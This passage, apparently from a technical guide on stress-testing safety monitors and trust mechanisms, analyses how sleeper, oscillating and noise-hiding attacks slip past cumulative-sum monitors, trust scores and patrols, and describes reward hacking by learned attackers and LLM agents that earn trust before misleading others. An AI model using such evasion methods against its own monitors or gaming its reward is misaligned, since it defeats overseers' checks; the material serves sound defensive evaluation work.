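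However, a fixed attack can stop working after the mechanism changes, even if the mechanism is still vulnerable. Suppose the gateway's designers raise the requirement for trust from 20 harmless steps to 21. The long-run harm from the old schedule, with 15 steps of attack and 20 of rest, falls from 0.151 units per step to zero, but a schedule with a 21-step rest still does 0.147. Testers should therefore keep the whole sweep in the regression suite and rerun it for each version, recalculating the values near the mechanism's constants. The three-mode attacker needs only its waiting time changed, and its long-run harm rate stays at 0.667.

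### When a constant attack is nearly the best possible

For some mechanisms, arithmetic gives an upper limit on the harm of any attack, and a very simple attack comes close to it. An example is the cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small signs of trouble so that a slow leak cannot go unnoticed. It keeps a running total

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − b)

where x_t is the harm at step t and b is an allowance per step. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds h. Assume for now that the monitor measures x_t exactly, without noise.

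The maximum of zero and a number is at least that number, so S_t ≥ S_(t−1) + x_t − b. Rearranging gives

x_t ≤ b + S_t − S_(t−1)

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the intermediate totals and leaves

x_1 + … + x_T ≤ bT + S_T − S_0 ≤ bT + h

The last step holds because S_0 is zero and, without an alarm, S_T is at most h. Therefore, no attacker can do more than bT + h units of harm without triggering an alarm, whatever it observes and however it was trained.

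With b = 0.5 and h = 5, the limit over 1,000 steps is 505 units. An attacker who does 0.5 units at every step keeps the total at zero and does 500, so training a neural network against this monitor could add at most 1%. Over ten steps, the limit is 10 units and the constant attack does only 5. Over T steps, the constant attack achieves T/(T + h/b) of the limit. Since h/b is 10 steps, the attack reaches 90% of the limit after 90 steps and 99% after 990.

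Another blind attack closes the gap over ten steps. If the attacker does 5.5 units of harm in the first step and 0.5 in each of the other nine, the total rises to 5 and stays there without an alarm, and the harm is exactly 10. The large strike would work equally well at any other step. The weakness is therefore structural rather than timing-dependent over both durations, and the gap appears because the constant attack is a poor schedule for a short test.

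The limit covers only the harm done before an alarm. If the attacker doesn't mind being caught, the harm from the step that sets off the alarm also counts. When one step can do at most m units of harm, the total up to and including the alarm is at most b(T − 1) + h + m. If the harm per step has no cap, the monitor cannot limit the damage from a single step.

### What noise changes

The derivation assumed that the attacker's acts alone determine the readings. Suppose instead that each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the first alarm ends the attack, even if it is a false one. A standard approximation for the average time to an alarm gives the following results for constant attacks on the same monitor:

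| Harm per step | Average steps until the alarm | Total harm by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 938 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 619 | 31 |
| 0.15 | 284 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 142 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The attack that could run forever without noise now lasts 38 steps on average. Of the strengths in the table, 0.15 does the most harm. An attacker who could see the running total would also have a reason to hold back when noise had pushed it up. A noise-free simulator can therefore fail to show a benefit of timing that exists in the real system.

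Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, analyse an attacker who switches on and off to avoid detection by such a monitor in an electricity network. Their monitor adds up statistical evidence of an attack. On average, the total rises with each active step and falls with each idle one. To keep the average total below a chosen level, the attacker must limit each active period to that level divided by the average rise, and make each idle period longer than the level divided by the average fall.

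The invented monitor is a special case. If an active attacker raises the reading by 1 and the noise follows a normal distribution, the evidence from each reading is x_t − 0.5. The total then rises by 0.5 on average in an active step and falls by 0.5 in an idle one. For a level of 5, the attacker can be active for at most 10 steps and must then be idle for more than 10, so its active share stays below one half. These conditions are necessary for avoiding the alarm but not sufficient. Kurt and colleagues point out that the attacker controls the total only on average and that a larger active share brings the alarm sooner.

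Noise also allows a stealthy attack to cause some alarms, because any noisy detector raises false ones and operators come to expect them. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes a zero-alarm attack, which always stays below the threshold, from a hidden attack, which sets off alarms exactly as often as noise normally does. During a zero-alarm attack, an operator might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped. A hidden attack avoids this and is also stronger. If 1% of steps normally cause an alarm, the attack can exceed the threshold at ten steps in every thousand, and the detector in the study doesn't limit by how much. A test that discards every attack that causes an alarm would exclude hidden attacks.

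Hashemi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole system and can read and overwrite every sensor. Such an attacker can cancel the noise in the readings the detector receives. Assuming no noise is therefore reasonable for this attacker, but wrong for one who only adds to the readings.

### Oscillating and sleeper attacks on trust scores

Attackers may try to exploit trust scores by alternating good and bad conduct, and researchers have written several such attacks by hand. The ReDS study analyzes an attacker who competes with one honest computer for a user's lookups. After each lookup, the new score is α times the latest result (1 for success, 0 for failure) plus (1 − α) times the old score. The user then picks a computer with probability proportional to its score raised to the power β.

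The values of α and β determine how much one attack lowers the attacker's chance of being picked next. Suppose both computers start with a score of 1. With α = 0.01, a failed lookup lowers the attacker's score to 0.99. If β is 1, its chance of being picked next falls only from 50% to 49.7%. If β is 100, the chance falls to 27%, because 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37. With α = 0.5 and β = 100, the score halves and the chance drops to almost zero.

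Akavipat and colleagues tested an attacker that starts attacking when its chance of being picked rises above an upper threshold and returns to honest behaviour when that chance falls below a lower one. With α = 0.01 and β = 100, no pair of thresholds let it attack more than 7.1% of lookups. The best pairs kept its score high and required it to behave honestly most of the time. An attacker that attacked at random, with a probability that depended on its chance of being picked, reached the same maximum. With α = 0.5 and β = 100, neither attacker could attack more than once.

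Two differently built attackers reached the same maximum, which is some evidence that the mechanism determines it. But both react to the same single quantity, and the study did not compute the best possible attack. The 7.1% figure also comes from only one setting. With α = 0.01 and β = 1, an attacker with a single threshold settled at a score of about 0.42 and was picked for about 32% of lookups. A score of 0.42 means it attacked about 58% of the lookups it received, or roughly 19% of all lookups. The study's conclusion that oscillating brings "little to no advantage" is therefore too strong for the more forgiving settings.

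A sleeper attack is even simpler, because the attacker behaves well until a set time and then strikes. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) tested one in a simulated network of 16 devices, five of them malicious. The network chooses trusted members to approve transactions, and the system flags a device as malicious when its trust score falls below 0.45. Three kinds of learning program, two of them based on neural networks, defended the network. The study measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged devices that are malicious with the share of malicious devices that the system flags. A perfect score is 1.

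The sleepers behaved well for 25 episodes and then attacked the trust scores of honest devices. F1 fell to between 0.11 and 0.16 for all three defenders. For comparison, flagging all 16 devices would give an F1 of 10/21, or 0.48. Against an attack the study calls adaptive, both neural-network defenders scored 1.00 and the simpler one scored 0.50.

The "adaptive" attack chose among five hand-written strategies, usually taking the one that had worked best so far and sometimes trying another at random. It was not a trained policy in the usual sense, so the comparison does not establish that a scripted attack can beat a trained one. None of the five strategies was to behave well for 25 episodes and then strike, so the adaptive attack could not have learned to act like the sleeper. The attacks also had different strength settings, and the study lists only one random seed. The study also included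 a three-mode attack, which switched between aggressive, strategic and recovery modes according to the attackers' trust. All three defenders caught it perfectly, which suggests that having several modes does not make an attack strong if its actions are easy to detect.

The defenders were limited too, since they could only decrease, keep or increase the share of devices chosen to approve transactions, and could not change how the system calculated trust. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that adjusting the share of approvers did not protect this trust score from this sleeper, though Padia and colleagues attribute the failure to a basic weakness of trust scores that respond to recent behaviour.

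*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) changed the trust rule itself in a study of language-model agents. The agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one attacker argues for a wrong answer. The defence gives each agent a trust weight based on ten warm-up questions with known answers, and the other agents see this weight next to its messages. One attacker always argued for wrong answers, and another answered the warm-up questions correctly before starting to mislead. For questions the agents got right without an attacker, the table shows the share of honest agents' initially correct answers that the attacker turned wrong.

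| Model | No trust weights | Frozen weights, always misleading | Frozen weights, good warm-up | Updated weights, good warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Frozen trust weights helped with every model against the attacker that always misled, but they were much worse than no defence against the attacker that behaved well at first, because they led the honest agents to believe it. Updating the weights on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of the harm, but for three of the five models this attacker still did better than it would have without trust weights.

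Abedini and colleagues call this attacker adaptive. It is adapted to the design, since it treats the warm-up questions differently, but it does not respond to anything during the attack. A script that switches after question ten would do the same. The attacker also never goes back to answering correctly to rebuild trust. One that did so on some later questions would be a harder test of the updated weights, and adding that third mode would take only a few more lines of instructions.

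### Selfish mining

Bitcoin is a rare case in which researchers wrote a state-machine attack by hand, later computed the best possible attack, and then trained an attacker. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared chain and earn a reward for each block that stays in it. If the chain splits, miners continue the longest branch, and blocks on the other branches earn nothing. A miner with 30% of the computing power should therefore earn about 30% of the rewards.

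Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority Is Not Enough*, showed that a miner can earn more by keeping new blocks secret. Their attack is a state machine whose state is mainly the length of the attacker's lead:

- With no lead, the attacker mines on the public chain and keeps any block it finds secret.
- If the others find a block when the lead is one, the attacker publishes its own block at once, and the two branches race.
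- If they find one when the lead is two, the attacker publishes everything and wins both blocks.
- With a longer lead, it publishes one block for each block the others find.
- If the others get ahead, it gives up and returns to the public chain.

The profit depends on the attacker's share of computing power and on γ, the fraction of the other miners who continue the attacker's branch in a race. The attack is profitable if the attacker's share exceeds (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which is one third when γ is 0 and one quarter when γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.5, Eyal and Sirer's formula gives a miner with 30% of the power 32.7% of the rewards, while one with 20% gets 18.2% and would do better to mine honestly.

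*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) computes the best strategy to within a small error. It treats mining as a decision problem with known probabilities, in which the attacker chooses among a few actions in each state. For γ = 0.5, the resulting attack becomes profitable at 23.21% of the computing power instead of 25%. The attacker gains partly by choosing better when to give up, and sometimes continues a secret branch that has fallen behind.

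The hand-written attack was close to the best, but a tester who ran only that attack would reach the wrong conclusion about miners whose power falls between the two thresholds. A miner with 24% of the power who followed Eyal and Sirer's rules would earn about 23.6% of the rewards, so Bitcoin would seem safe from this miner. The same miner would make a profit with the computed strategy.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *SquirRL*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and recovered the known optimal strategy for Bitcoin. This result is more useful to a tester than beating the hand-written attack would have been, because it checks the training method against a known answer. They then applied the method to problems with no known answer, such as several selfish miners competing with each other. Those results suggest, but do not prove, that selfish mining stops being profitable when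 more than two miners try it.

### Searching for the rules of a state machine

A state machine whose thresholds, or even rules, come from an automated search is a middle option between a hand-written state machine and a neural network. Evolutionary search is a natural method. The tester starts with a population of state machines, runs each one against the mechanism, and keeps those that do the most harm. The tester then makes new machines by copying the kept ones with small random changes or by combining two of them, and repeats the cycle. With 50 machines, 40 generations and 20 test runs per machine, the search takes 40,000 runs.

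In the invented gateway, such a search might fail if every machine starts with a rest shorter than 20 steps and no reaction to alerts. All of these machines have a long-run harm rate of zero, so a rest of 19 steps scores no better than one of 5. Starting from the best schedule in the sweep, with 15 steps on and 20 off, avoids this problem. If a random change then adds the rule "do nothing harmful during an alert", the harm rate rises from 0.151 to 0.286. The attacker no longer loses trust, so it doesn't need to rest, and each further change that shortens its rests increases the harm. The rate is 0.4 with a rest of ten steps and 0.667, the highest possible, with no rest.

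*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) gives an early example of evolved rules that exploit fixed opponents. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Each evolved rule was a table of replies to every possible history of the last three rounds, and Axelrod scored the rules against eight fixed opponents. In about a quarter of 40 runs, the search found rules that did substantially better than tit for tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, which had won his earlier tournaments. These rules began with an uncooperative move, and their later moves depended on whether the reply showed that the opponent could be exploited. However, they were fitted to those eight opponents and could do badly against others.

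An evolved state machine counts as a learned attack, so a test report should state its search budget, as it should for a hand-written attack whose parameters come from a sweep. Once the search ends, the tester can still read the machine, delete rules it never uses and add it to the regression suite. Like any trained attacker, the machine is limited to what the tester gives it. On the gateway, for example, a search could find the rule about alerts only if alerts were among the machine's inputs.

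## Training the learned attacker and checking that it has learned

Before training begins, the tester makes most of the decisions that limit a learned attack. They decide what the attacker observes, what it can do, what it is rewarded for and how far ahead it plans. They also choose an algorithm, the number of training runs and which version of the attacker to keep. A bad choice usually weakens the attacker, so the mechanism looks safer than it is and S comes out too high. A few bad choices have the opposite effect.

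### Observations and actions

The observations determine what the attacker knows in the threat model, so they should include everything a real attacker could see and nothing more. Testers can easily leave out a clock and a record of the attacker's recent actions and their results, which the attacker on Scheme T lacked. On the invented gateway, which grants trust after 20 harmless steps, an attacker that remembers only its last 10 steps can't tell whether it has behaved well for 12 steps or 19. The tester can include more past steps in the observations, add a count of harmless steps, or use a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next.

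Which inputs matter to a learned attacker depends on its opponent, as research on the game FlipIt shows. As in the game that Cadet and colleagues simulated, two players take a resource from each other. They lose points for each move and earn points for every tick they hold the resource. In FlipIt, however, they can't check who holds it, and they learn when the other has moved only by moving themselves. If the defender retakes the resource every 50 ticks, for example by changing a password, the game becomes a test of a safety mechanism that runs on a fixed schedule.

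Oakley and Oprea (2019, *QFlip*) trained a player for this game. The player needs to know the time since its opponent's last known move if the opponent moves at fixed intervals. That input is useless against an opponent that is equally likely to move at every moment. The best reply is then to move at regular intervals, so the player needs the time since its own last move. With both inputs, the player came close to the best possible result against either opponent without knowing which one it faced. However, it took much longer to learn because it had to try every combination of the two times, so extra inputs use up search budget.

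Inputs can also be too coarse. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, retrained a program that looks for flaws in web applications. The original design gave the program the same input for several different situations. When they gave each situation its own input, the share of flaws found rose from 75% to 85% over 20 runs. They call the improvement significant, but the 95% confidence intervals, 59–91% and 77–94%, overlap so much that the improvement could be due to chance.

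The list of actions determines what the attacker can discover by chance. Suppose the gateway's attacker starts training by choosing "harmless" or "harmful" with equal probability at each step. On average, it takes about 2.1 million steps to choose "harmless" 20 times in a row and earn trust for the first time. Until then every harmful act fails, so the attacker has no successful attack to learn from. If it starts by choosing "harmless" 95% of the time, the average wait is only 36 steps. The tester could also add a single action that means "behave well for 20 steps".

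Such shortcuts are legitimate, but they put some of the tester's knowledge into the attack. To measure how much of the harm comes from the list of actions alone, McFadden and colleagues recommend running an attacker that picks actions at random. In their simulation of software that tries to evade a malware detector, the random attacker achieved much of what the trained attackers did. Access to the detector's internal state did not reliably improve the attackers' results, so more knowledge doesn't guarantee a stronger learned attack.

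### Reward, horizon and discount

The attacker's reward should be the harm that gets past the mechanism, measured in the same unit as the test's harm rate. Early in training, this harm may be so rare that the attacker learns nothing, which is why testers often reward intermediate steps instead. The attacker may then collect those rewards without doing more harm, as happened when Haroon and colleagues' reward encouraged constant jamming.

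*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that CyberWheel, a simulator of network attack and defence, by default rewarded both the attacker and the defender when the attacker hit a decoy. A decoy is a fake server that the defender sets up as a trap, so both sides could raise their scores without any damage to a real server. Masukawa and colleagues replaced the attacker's reward for hitting a decoy with a penalty.

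Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A low γ can make a patient attack look worse than a hasty one. Suppose an attacker can do 0.1 units of harm at any step, or wait through 20 harmless steps and then do 5 units at once. Either harmful act restarts the wait. The patient attack has the higher harm rate, 5/21 or about 0.24 per step, but its discounted value may be lower:

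| Discount factor | Discounted value of small acts at every step | Discounted value of the patient attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 21.5 |

With γ below about 0.93, perfect training would produce the weaker attack. More seeds or more training steps wouldn't help.

The right discount factor, γ, also depends on how the reward is built. In *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, Greige and Chin (2020) subtracted 4 points for each move and gave 1 point for each tick in control. Even a well-timed move therefore lowered the player's score at first, so they set γ as high as they could. Oakley and Oprea instead rewarded a successful move immediately with its expected gain, which let their player learn with γ set to zero.

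The horizon is the length of a training episode. If episodes on the gateway last 20 steps, no attacker gains from earning trust. A short horizon can also exaggerate the harm, because it cuts off penalties. Under the random checks of Scheme R, no attacker can average more than 0.2 units of harm per step in the long run. In an episode of only five steps, attacking at every step averages 0.54 units per step, because most of the 15-step suspension falls after the episode ends.

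An attacker that knows when the episode ends can also learn to attack in the last few steps, when being caught carries no penalty. Greige and Chin describe preventing this in simulations of endless games by ending the episode with the same small probability at every step. If a real attacker would have a deadline, the tester should let the learned attacker know when the episode ends.

### Algorithm, seeds and checkpoint

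QFlip uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. After each action the algorithm updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + (1/n) × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and n is the number of times the player has tried a in s. The player usually chooses the action with the higher estimate and sometimes explores by choosing an action at random.

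Oakley and Oprea prove that with γ = 0, QFlip eventually learns the best reply to an opponent that moves at fixed intervals. Waiting always earns zero. Moving while already in control loses the fee, and moving after the opponent has taken over earns a positive amount. One try of each action is therefore enough to rank the two correctly. When two estimates are equal the player chooses between them at random, so sooner or later it tries the right move. (The theorem as printed gives the player the time since its own last move, but the proof uses the time since the opponent's.)

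With γ = 0.8 and no exploration, 19 of 50 training runs ended well short of the best result. To see how this can happen, suppose the opponent moves every 50 ticks and the best reply is to move one tick later, but the player's first successful move comes one tick after that and earns a reward of 5. Waiting at the right tick then leads to a situation worth 5, so the estimated value of waiting there rises to 0.8 × 5 = 4. The estimate for moving at that tick is still zero, because the player has never tried it. From then on, the player always waits at that tick and never learns that moving would be better.

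Three of the 50 runs failed when the player began by exploring 10% of the time, and none failed when it began at 50%. With γ = 0, exploration only slowed learning. The player came close to the best result within 8,000 ticks if it didn't explore and rarely moved in unfamiliar situations, but needed 64,000 if it explored a lot. A tester therefore can't assume that a setting from a published success will work when the other settings differ. When McFadden and colleagues changed single settings of PPO, a widely used algorithm, in a network-defence simulator, final scores differed greatly, even averaged over 20 runs.

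Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines its random choices. In the worst QFlip setting, 38% of runs fail, so a tester who trains only one attacker has that chance of getting a weak one. At that rate, the chance that five independent runs all fail is less than 1%. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Researchers evaluating a training method want to know how well it works on average, but a safety test needs the strongest attack that any training run produced, since a real attacker needs only one attack to succeed. The tester should still report the spread across runs. If the best of ten attackers does far more harm than the other nine, an eleventh might do even more.

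Finally, the tester chooses which checkpoint, or saved copy of the attacker, to use. Further training can make an attacker worse, so the final copy isn't always the strongest. The tester can save copies at intervals, choose the most harmful one and measure its harm again in fresh episodes, as with the leading schedules in a sweep. Masukawa and colleagues report their attackers after a set number of training steps, 150 in one simulator and 1,000 in the other, with three runs for each method. Using a set number gives the tester less opportunity to pick a copy that did well by chance, but it may miss the strongest copy.

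### How common these faults are

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied reinforcement learning with neural networks to computer security. They selected papers from leading venues or with many citations. In 31 of them, the program was trained as an attacker to evade detectors, break into networks or search for flaws. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. The table gives the faults that matter most for a learned attacker.

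| Fault | Clearly present | Partly present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence that training had settled | 42% | 29% |
| No analysis of variation between runs | 58% | 9% |
| Training settings missing | 32% | 36% |
| Hidden information treated as if the program could see it | 30% | 30% |
| No evidence that the gains came from learning | 23% | 27% |
| Changes in the task ignored, such as a new strategy by the other side | 35% | 20% |

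Some of these figures reflect missing evidence, so an attacker may have learned well even if the paper shows no learning curve. McFadden and colleagues also accept any stable policy as settled, even a poor one, so a paper without the first fault could still use a weak attacker.

### Check 1: the learner matches every fixed attack

The learner should be able to carry out every fixed attack in the test and should do at least as much harm as each. To check that it can carry out a fixed attack, the tester trains the learner's network to imitate the attack and measures how much harm the copy does. If the copy does less harm than the original, the network probably lacks an input, an action or enough memory. If the copy does as much harm, the tester can save it, so that later training can't lose it, and start reinforcement learning from it.

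Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, provide the data for the second part. In their simulations, robots patrol a building while an intruder watches them. The intruder gets one attempt within a time limit, and succeeds by spending 30, 90 or 180 seconds at a location without a robot arriving. They compared five intruders:

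- The random intruder picks a place and a time by chance.
- The deterministic intruder strikes at the first location it sees a robot leave.
- An older learner, from earlier work by two of the researchers, estimates the chance of success in different situations.
- A new learner trains a small neural network from scratch while it watches. Once enough time has passed, it labels each earlier moment according to whether an attack would have succeeded. It spends at least half of its time limit learning before it may strike.
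- The full-knowledge intruder foresees every movement of the robots, including random ones, and so succeeds whenever success is possible at all.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four patrol methods. DTAP, ER and CBLS are published methods that aim to leave no location unvisited for long. Under RAND, each robot picks its next location at random.

| Patrol method | Random | Deterministic | Older learner | New learner | Full knowledge |
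| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTAP | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| ER | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| CBLS | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| RAND | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The older learner failed the check, since it did about as well as chance and much worse than the deterministic intruder against DTAP. It had at most one hour to learn in these tests, and Ward and colleagues note that it had done better in earlier tests with six.

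The choice of learner also changed the measured S for these intruders. With a time limit of 20 minutes, the random intruder succeeded in 53% of attempts, the older learner in 51%, the new learner in 71% and the full-knowledge intruder in 96%. If success rates stand in for harm rates and the random intruder is the blind attack, the older learner gives a measured S of 1.04, which is impossible for a true S. The new learner gives 0.75. The full-knowledge intruder gives 0.55, but it foresees random movements, which no real intruder could do. The true S for this blind attack therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.75.

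The new learner passes in all the simulated averages but not in every test with real robots. With 20 minutes and a 30-second attack, the deterministic intruder succeeded in all 25 recorded patrols and the new learner in 23. A gap of two patrols may be due to chance, so a tester who sees one this small should run more trials before concluding that the training failed.

The *Trident* experiments include a clearer failure. Masukawa and colleagues attacked four trained defenders in CAGE 4, a simulated military network. The table gives the defender's average score per episode, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

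| Defender | Default hand-written attacker | Attacker trained with PPO | Trident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNN | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| MARL | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

Trident is a trained language model that plans an attack strategy, which a second model turns into a program. Against HMARL4, Trident lowered the defender's score far more than the hand-written default attacker did, while the attacker trained with PPO did much less damage than the default. A tester with only the PPO and default attackers might have concluded that the default was close to the strongest possible attack.

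Masukawa and colleagues conclude that heuristic (hand-written) attackers are "weak evaluators". Their scores support this for the default attackers, but the comparison left out the many other hand-written attackers they used to produce training data. Testing those might have narrowed the gap between hand-written and learned attackers. No learned method was always best. In CyberWheel, PPO lowered the defender's score from 4,575 to −66, and Trident lowered it to 36.

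The headline figure, an average loss of 628% across the four CAGE 4 defenders, is hard to interpret because each percentage depends on how well the defender did against the default attacker. Trident drove HMARL4 to the lowest score of the four, yet HMARL4 had the smallest percentage loss, 138%.

### Check 2: the learner finds a planted weakness

The tester puts a fault into a copy of the mechanism, trains the learner against that copy with the usual settings and search budget, and checks whether the learner finds the fault. For example, the tester could change the gateway so that it lets a trusted agent's harmful acts through on the last step of every five-step alert. The attacker can then succeed on one more step in every 15, on average, so the maximum harm rate rises from 0.667 to 0.733. A learner that stays at 0.667 has missed the fault. It may need more memory, because an attacker that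 sees only whether an alert is on can't tell the first step of an alert from the last.

A planted fault must be about as hard to find as the faults the tester is worried about. McFadden and colleagues trained a program to search for flaws in database-backed web applications. It found 89% of the flaws in test applications that passed user input along unchanged, but only 41% in applications that cleaned the input first. A version trained only on applications that didn't clean the input found 30% of the flaws in those that did. A tester who planted only the easier flaws would have concluded that the program could find nearly all flaws.

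It helps to plant several faults, some that the attacker can exploit just by tracking the time and others that require it to remember what it has observed. The tester should hold at least one back until the training settings are final. Otherwise, they may keep adjusting the settings until the attacker finds the planted faults, without making it any better at finding unknown ones.

### Check 3: the learner reaches a known optimum

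Testers can calculate the best attack for some simple mechanisms, as researchers did for Bitcoin before SquirRL trained an attacker to find it again. The calculation is easier for FlipIt. Against an opponent that moves every 50 ticks, a player who always moves one tick later holds the resource for 49 of every 50 ticks. With a fee of 25 per move, the best possible reward is (49 − 25)/50 = 0.48 per tick. Oakley and Oprea's player reached 0.478 when it learned with γ = 0 and no exploration.

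The target depends on the simulator's rules. In Greige and Chin's version, the player they trained wins ties. That player could move at the same tick as the opponent and never lose control, so with the same fee the best result would be (50 − 25)/50 = 0.50. A tester who used the other version's target of 0.48 here would accept a player that was always one tick late.

Passing this check is evidence only that the learner works on similar problems. A real mechanism may have more hidden information, longer delays or rarer openings than the solved one. For more relevant evidence, the tester can use a version of the real mechanism as the test case, simplified until they can calculate the best attack on it. For the gateway, a version that grants trust after three harmless steps keeps the same structure and is small enough to solve exactly.

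### Check 4: the harm has levelled off

The tester should plot harm against the search budget, with a separate curve for each seed. Doubling the budget several times is more informative than adding a few more steps at the end. If the last two doublings barely increased the harm, further training with the same method probably won't increase it much.

The training time needed can vary greatly with a single number in the rules, such as the fee for each move. Oakley and Oprea also tested QFlip against an opponent that moves at random, every 100 ticks on average. When the fee was low, QFlip was close to the best result after 16,000 ticks. The best plan is to move every 53 ticks with a fee of 10, but every 389 ticks with a fee of 90, and the player has to try each waiting time many times. Some of these experiments ran for about 4.1 million ticks. A tester who used the same training time for every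 version of a mechanism could therefore mistake slow learning for a safer design.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the attacker has finished learning. On the gateway, an attacker that starts with random actions causes no harm for about two million steps on average, so a tester who stopped after one million would usually see a flat line at zero. Curves can also level off because the learner is too simple. Ward and colleagues kept their new learner's network small so that it could learn quickly, and it improved little after an hour. By then it succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 97% for the full-knowledge intruder. The intruder's foresight explains an unknown part of that gap, and a larger network trained for longer might have closed some of the rest.

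### Check 5: the successes are real harm

The first four checks are about attackers that do too little harm. An attacker can also appear to do more harm than it does by exploiting errors in the program that scores its results. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a learner raises its reward without achieving what the reward is supposed to measure. If a scorer wrongly counts 2% of harmless results as harm, 1,000 harmless attempts will produce about 20 false successes, and training then reinforces whatever led to them.

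Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, encountered this problem while alternately training an attacker and a defender for language models. A language-model judge scores each response 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial or 1 for unsafe. An attacker trained only on this score could earn high rewards with attacks that had lost their intended meaning, producing responses that no longer matched the request it was supposed to get answered.

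The attacker now receives a reward only if its message remains similar enough to the original request. This saves computation because the check comes before the target model has to respond. But a message can stay close to the request and still produce an irrelevant response, so a tester should also read a sample of the responses.

Scoring the attacks again with a judge that wasn't used in training can show how much the result depends on the training judge. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had an average success rate of 93% according to the judge it trained with and 86% according to a different one. For an older attack, which predates the first judge, the rates were 75% and 41%. Judges' scores can therefore differ widely even when the attacker trained against neither judge, so a report has to name the judge along with the success rate.

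In a simulator, the tester can count harm from the system's true state, using code separate from the reward. The tester must count harm from the fixed attacks in the same way. If scoring errors inflate only the learned attack's harm, the measured S will be too low, and a structural weakness will look timing-dependent.

### When training is unstable

If these checks keep failing, it can be reasonable to rely on fixed attacks, which add no training noise to a comparison between two versions of a mechanism. With QFlip's worst setting, results ranged from 0.417 to 0.478 against the same opponent, so one training run per version could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05. Teams with little computing power may also get more from a thorough sweep of schedules than from one badly trained network, since a weak learner can make a mechanism look safe and give people too much confidence in the result.

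However, a fixed attack can give consistent but misleading results. In the patrol study, the deterministic intruder did best against DTAP and worst against CBLS and RAND, so a tester who used it alone would have ranked DTAP as the least secure method. Yet both the new learner and the full-knowledge intruder had the least success against DTAP. The deterministic intruder did badly against the other methods partly because their robots often turned straight back to a location they had just left. The random intruder, the simplest of the five, produced the same ranking of all four methods as the new learner.

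A fixed attack is least informative when the mechanism's designers have already trained against it. McFadden and colleagues trained a network defender against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server. On a scale where zero is best, the defender scored −19 against that attacker and −104 against one that takes over the rest of the network on the way to the server. A defender trained against both scored −40 and −79, respectively. The second attacker was also a hand-written script, so a wider choice of fixed attacks would have been enough to reveal the problem.

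Testers should therefore run both fixed and learned attacks and use the highest harm rate either achieves as a lower bound on the harm rate of the best possible attack. When the learned attack does less harm than a fixed one, they should report that the training failed and shouldn't cite the learned result as evidence of safety. They can also freeze the strongest learned attackers, add them to the regression suite, and train new ones when the mechanism changes substantially.

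## A full comparison: jamming attacks on controllers with a safety override

In a September 2026 preprint, Haroon and colleagues tested three jamming attacks, one periodic, one rule-based and one learned, against the same twelve controllers. Each controller has to keep a simulated machine upright or level, and each attacker blocks the link that carries the controller's commands. Nine of the controllers have a safety override. Earlier sections include individual results from these experiments.

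### The machines and the override

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, had built the controllers a few months earlier to find out how rarely a controller can send commands without losing control. They used three machines:

- The pendulum is a one-metre rod with a motor at its pivot. It starts within 6° of upright and crashes if it tilts more than 60°.
- The cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart. It crashes if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre, the same limits as in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning.
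- The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, simplified so that it flies in a vertical plane. It has to hover, and crashes if it tilts more than 30° or drifts more than 2.5 metres sideways, up or down.

An episode lasts 50 seconds unless the machine crashes first. Each tick lasts 0.05 seconds on the pendulum and 0.04 seconds on the other two machines.

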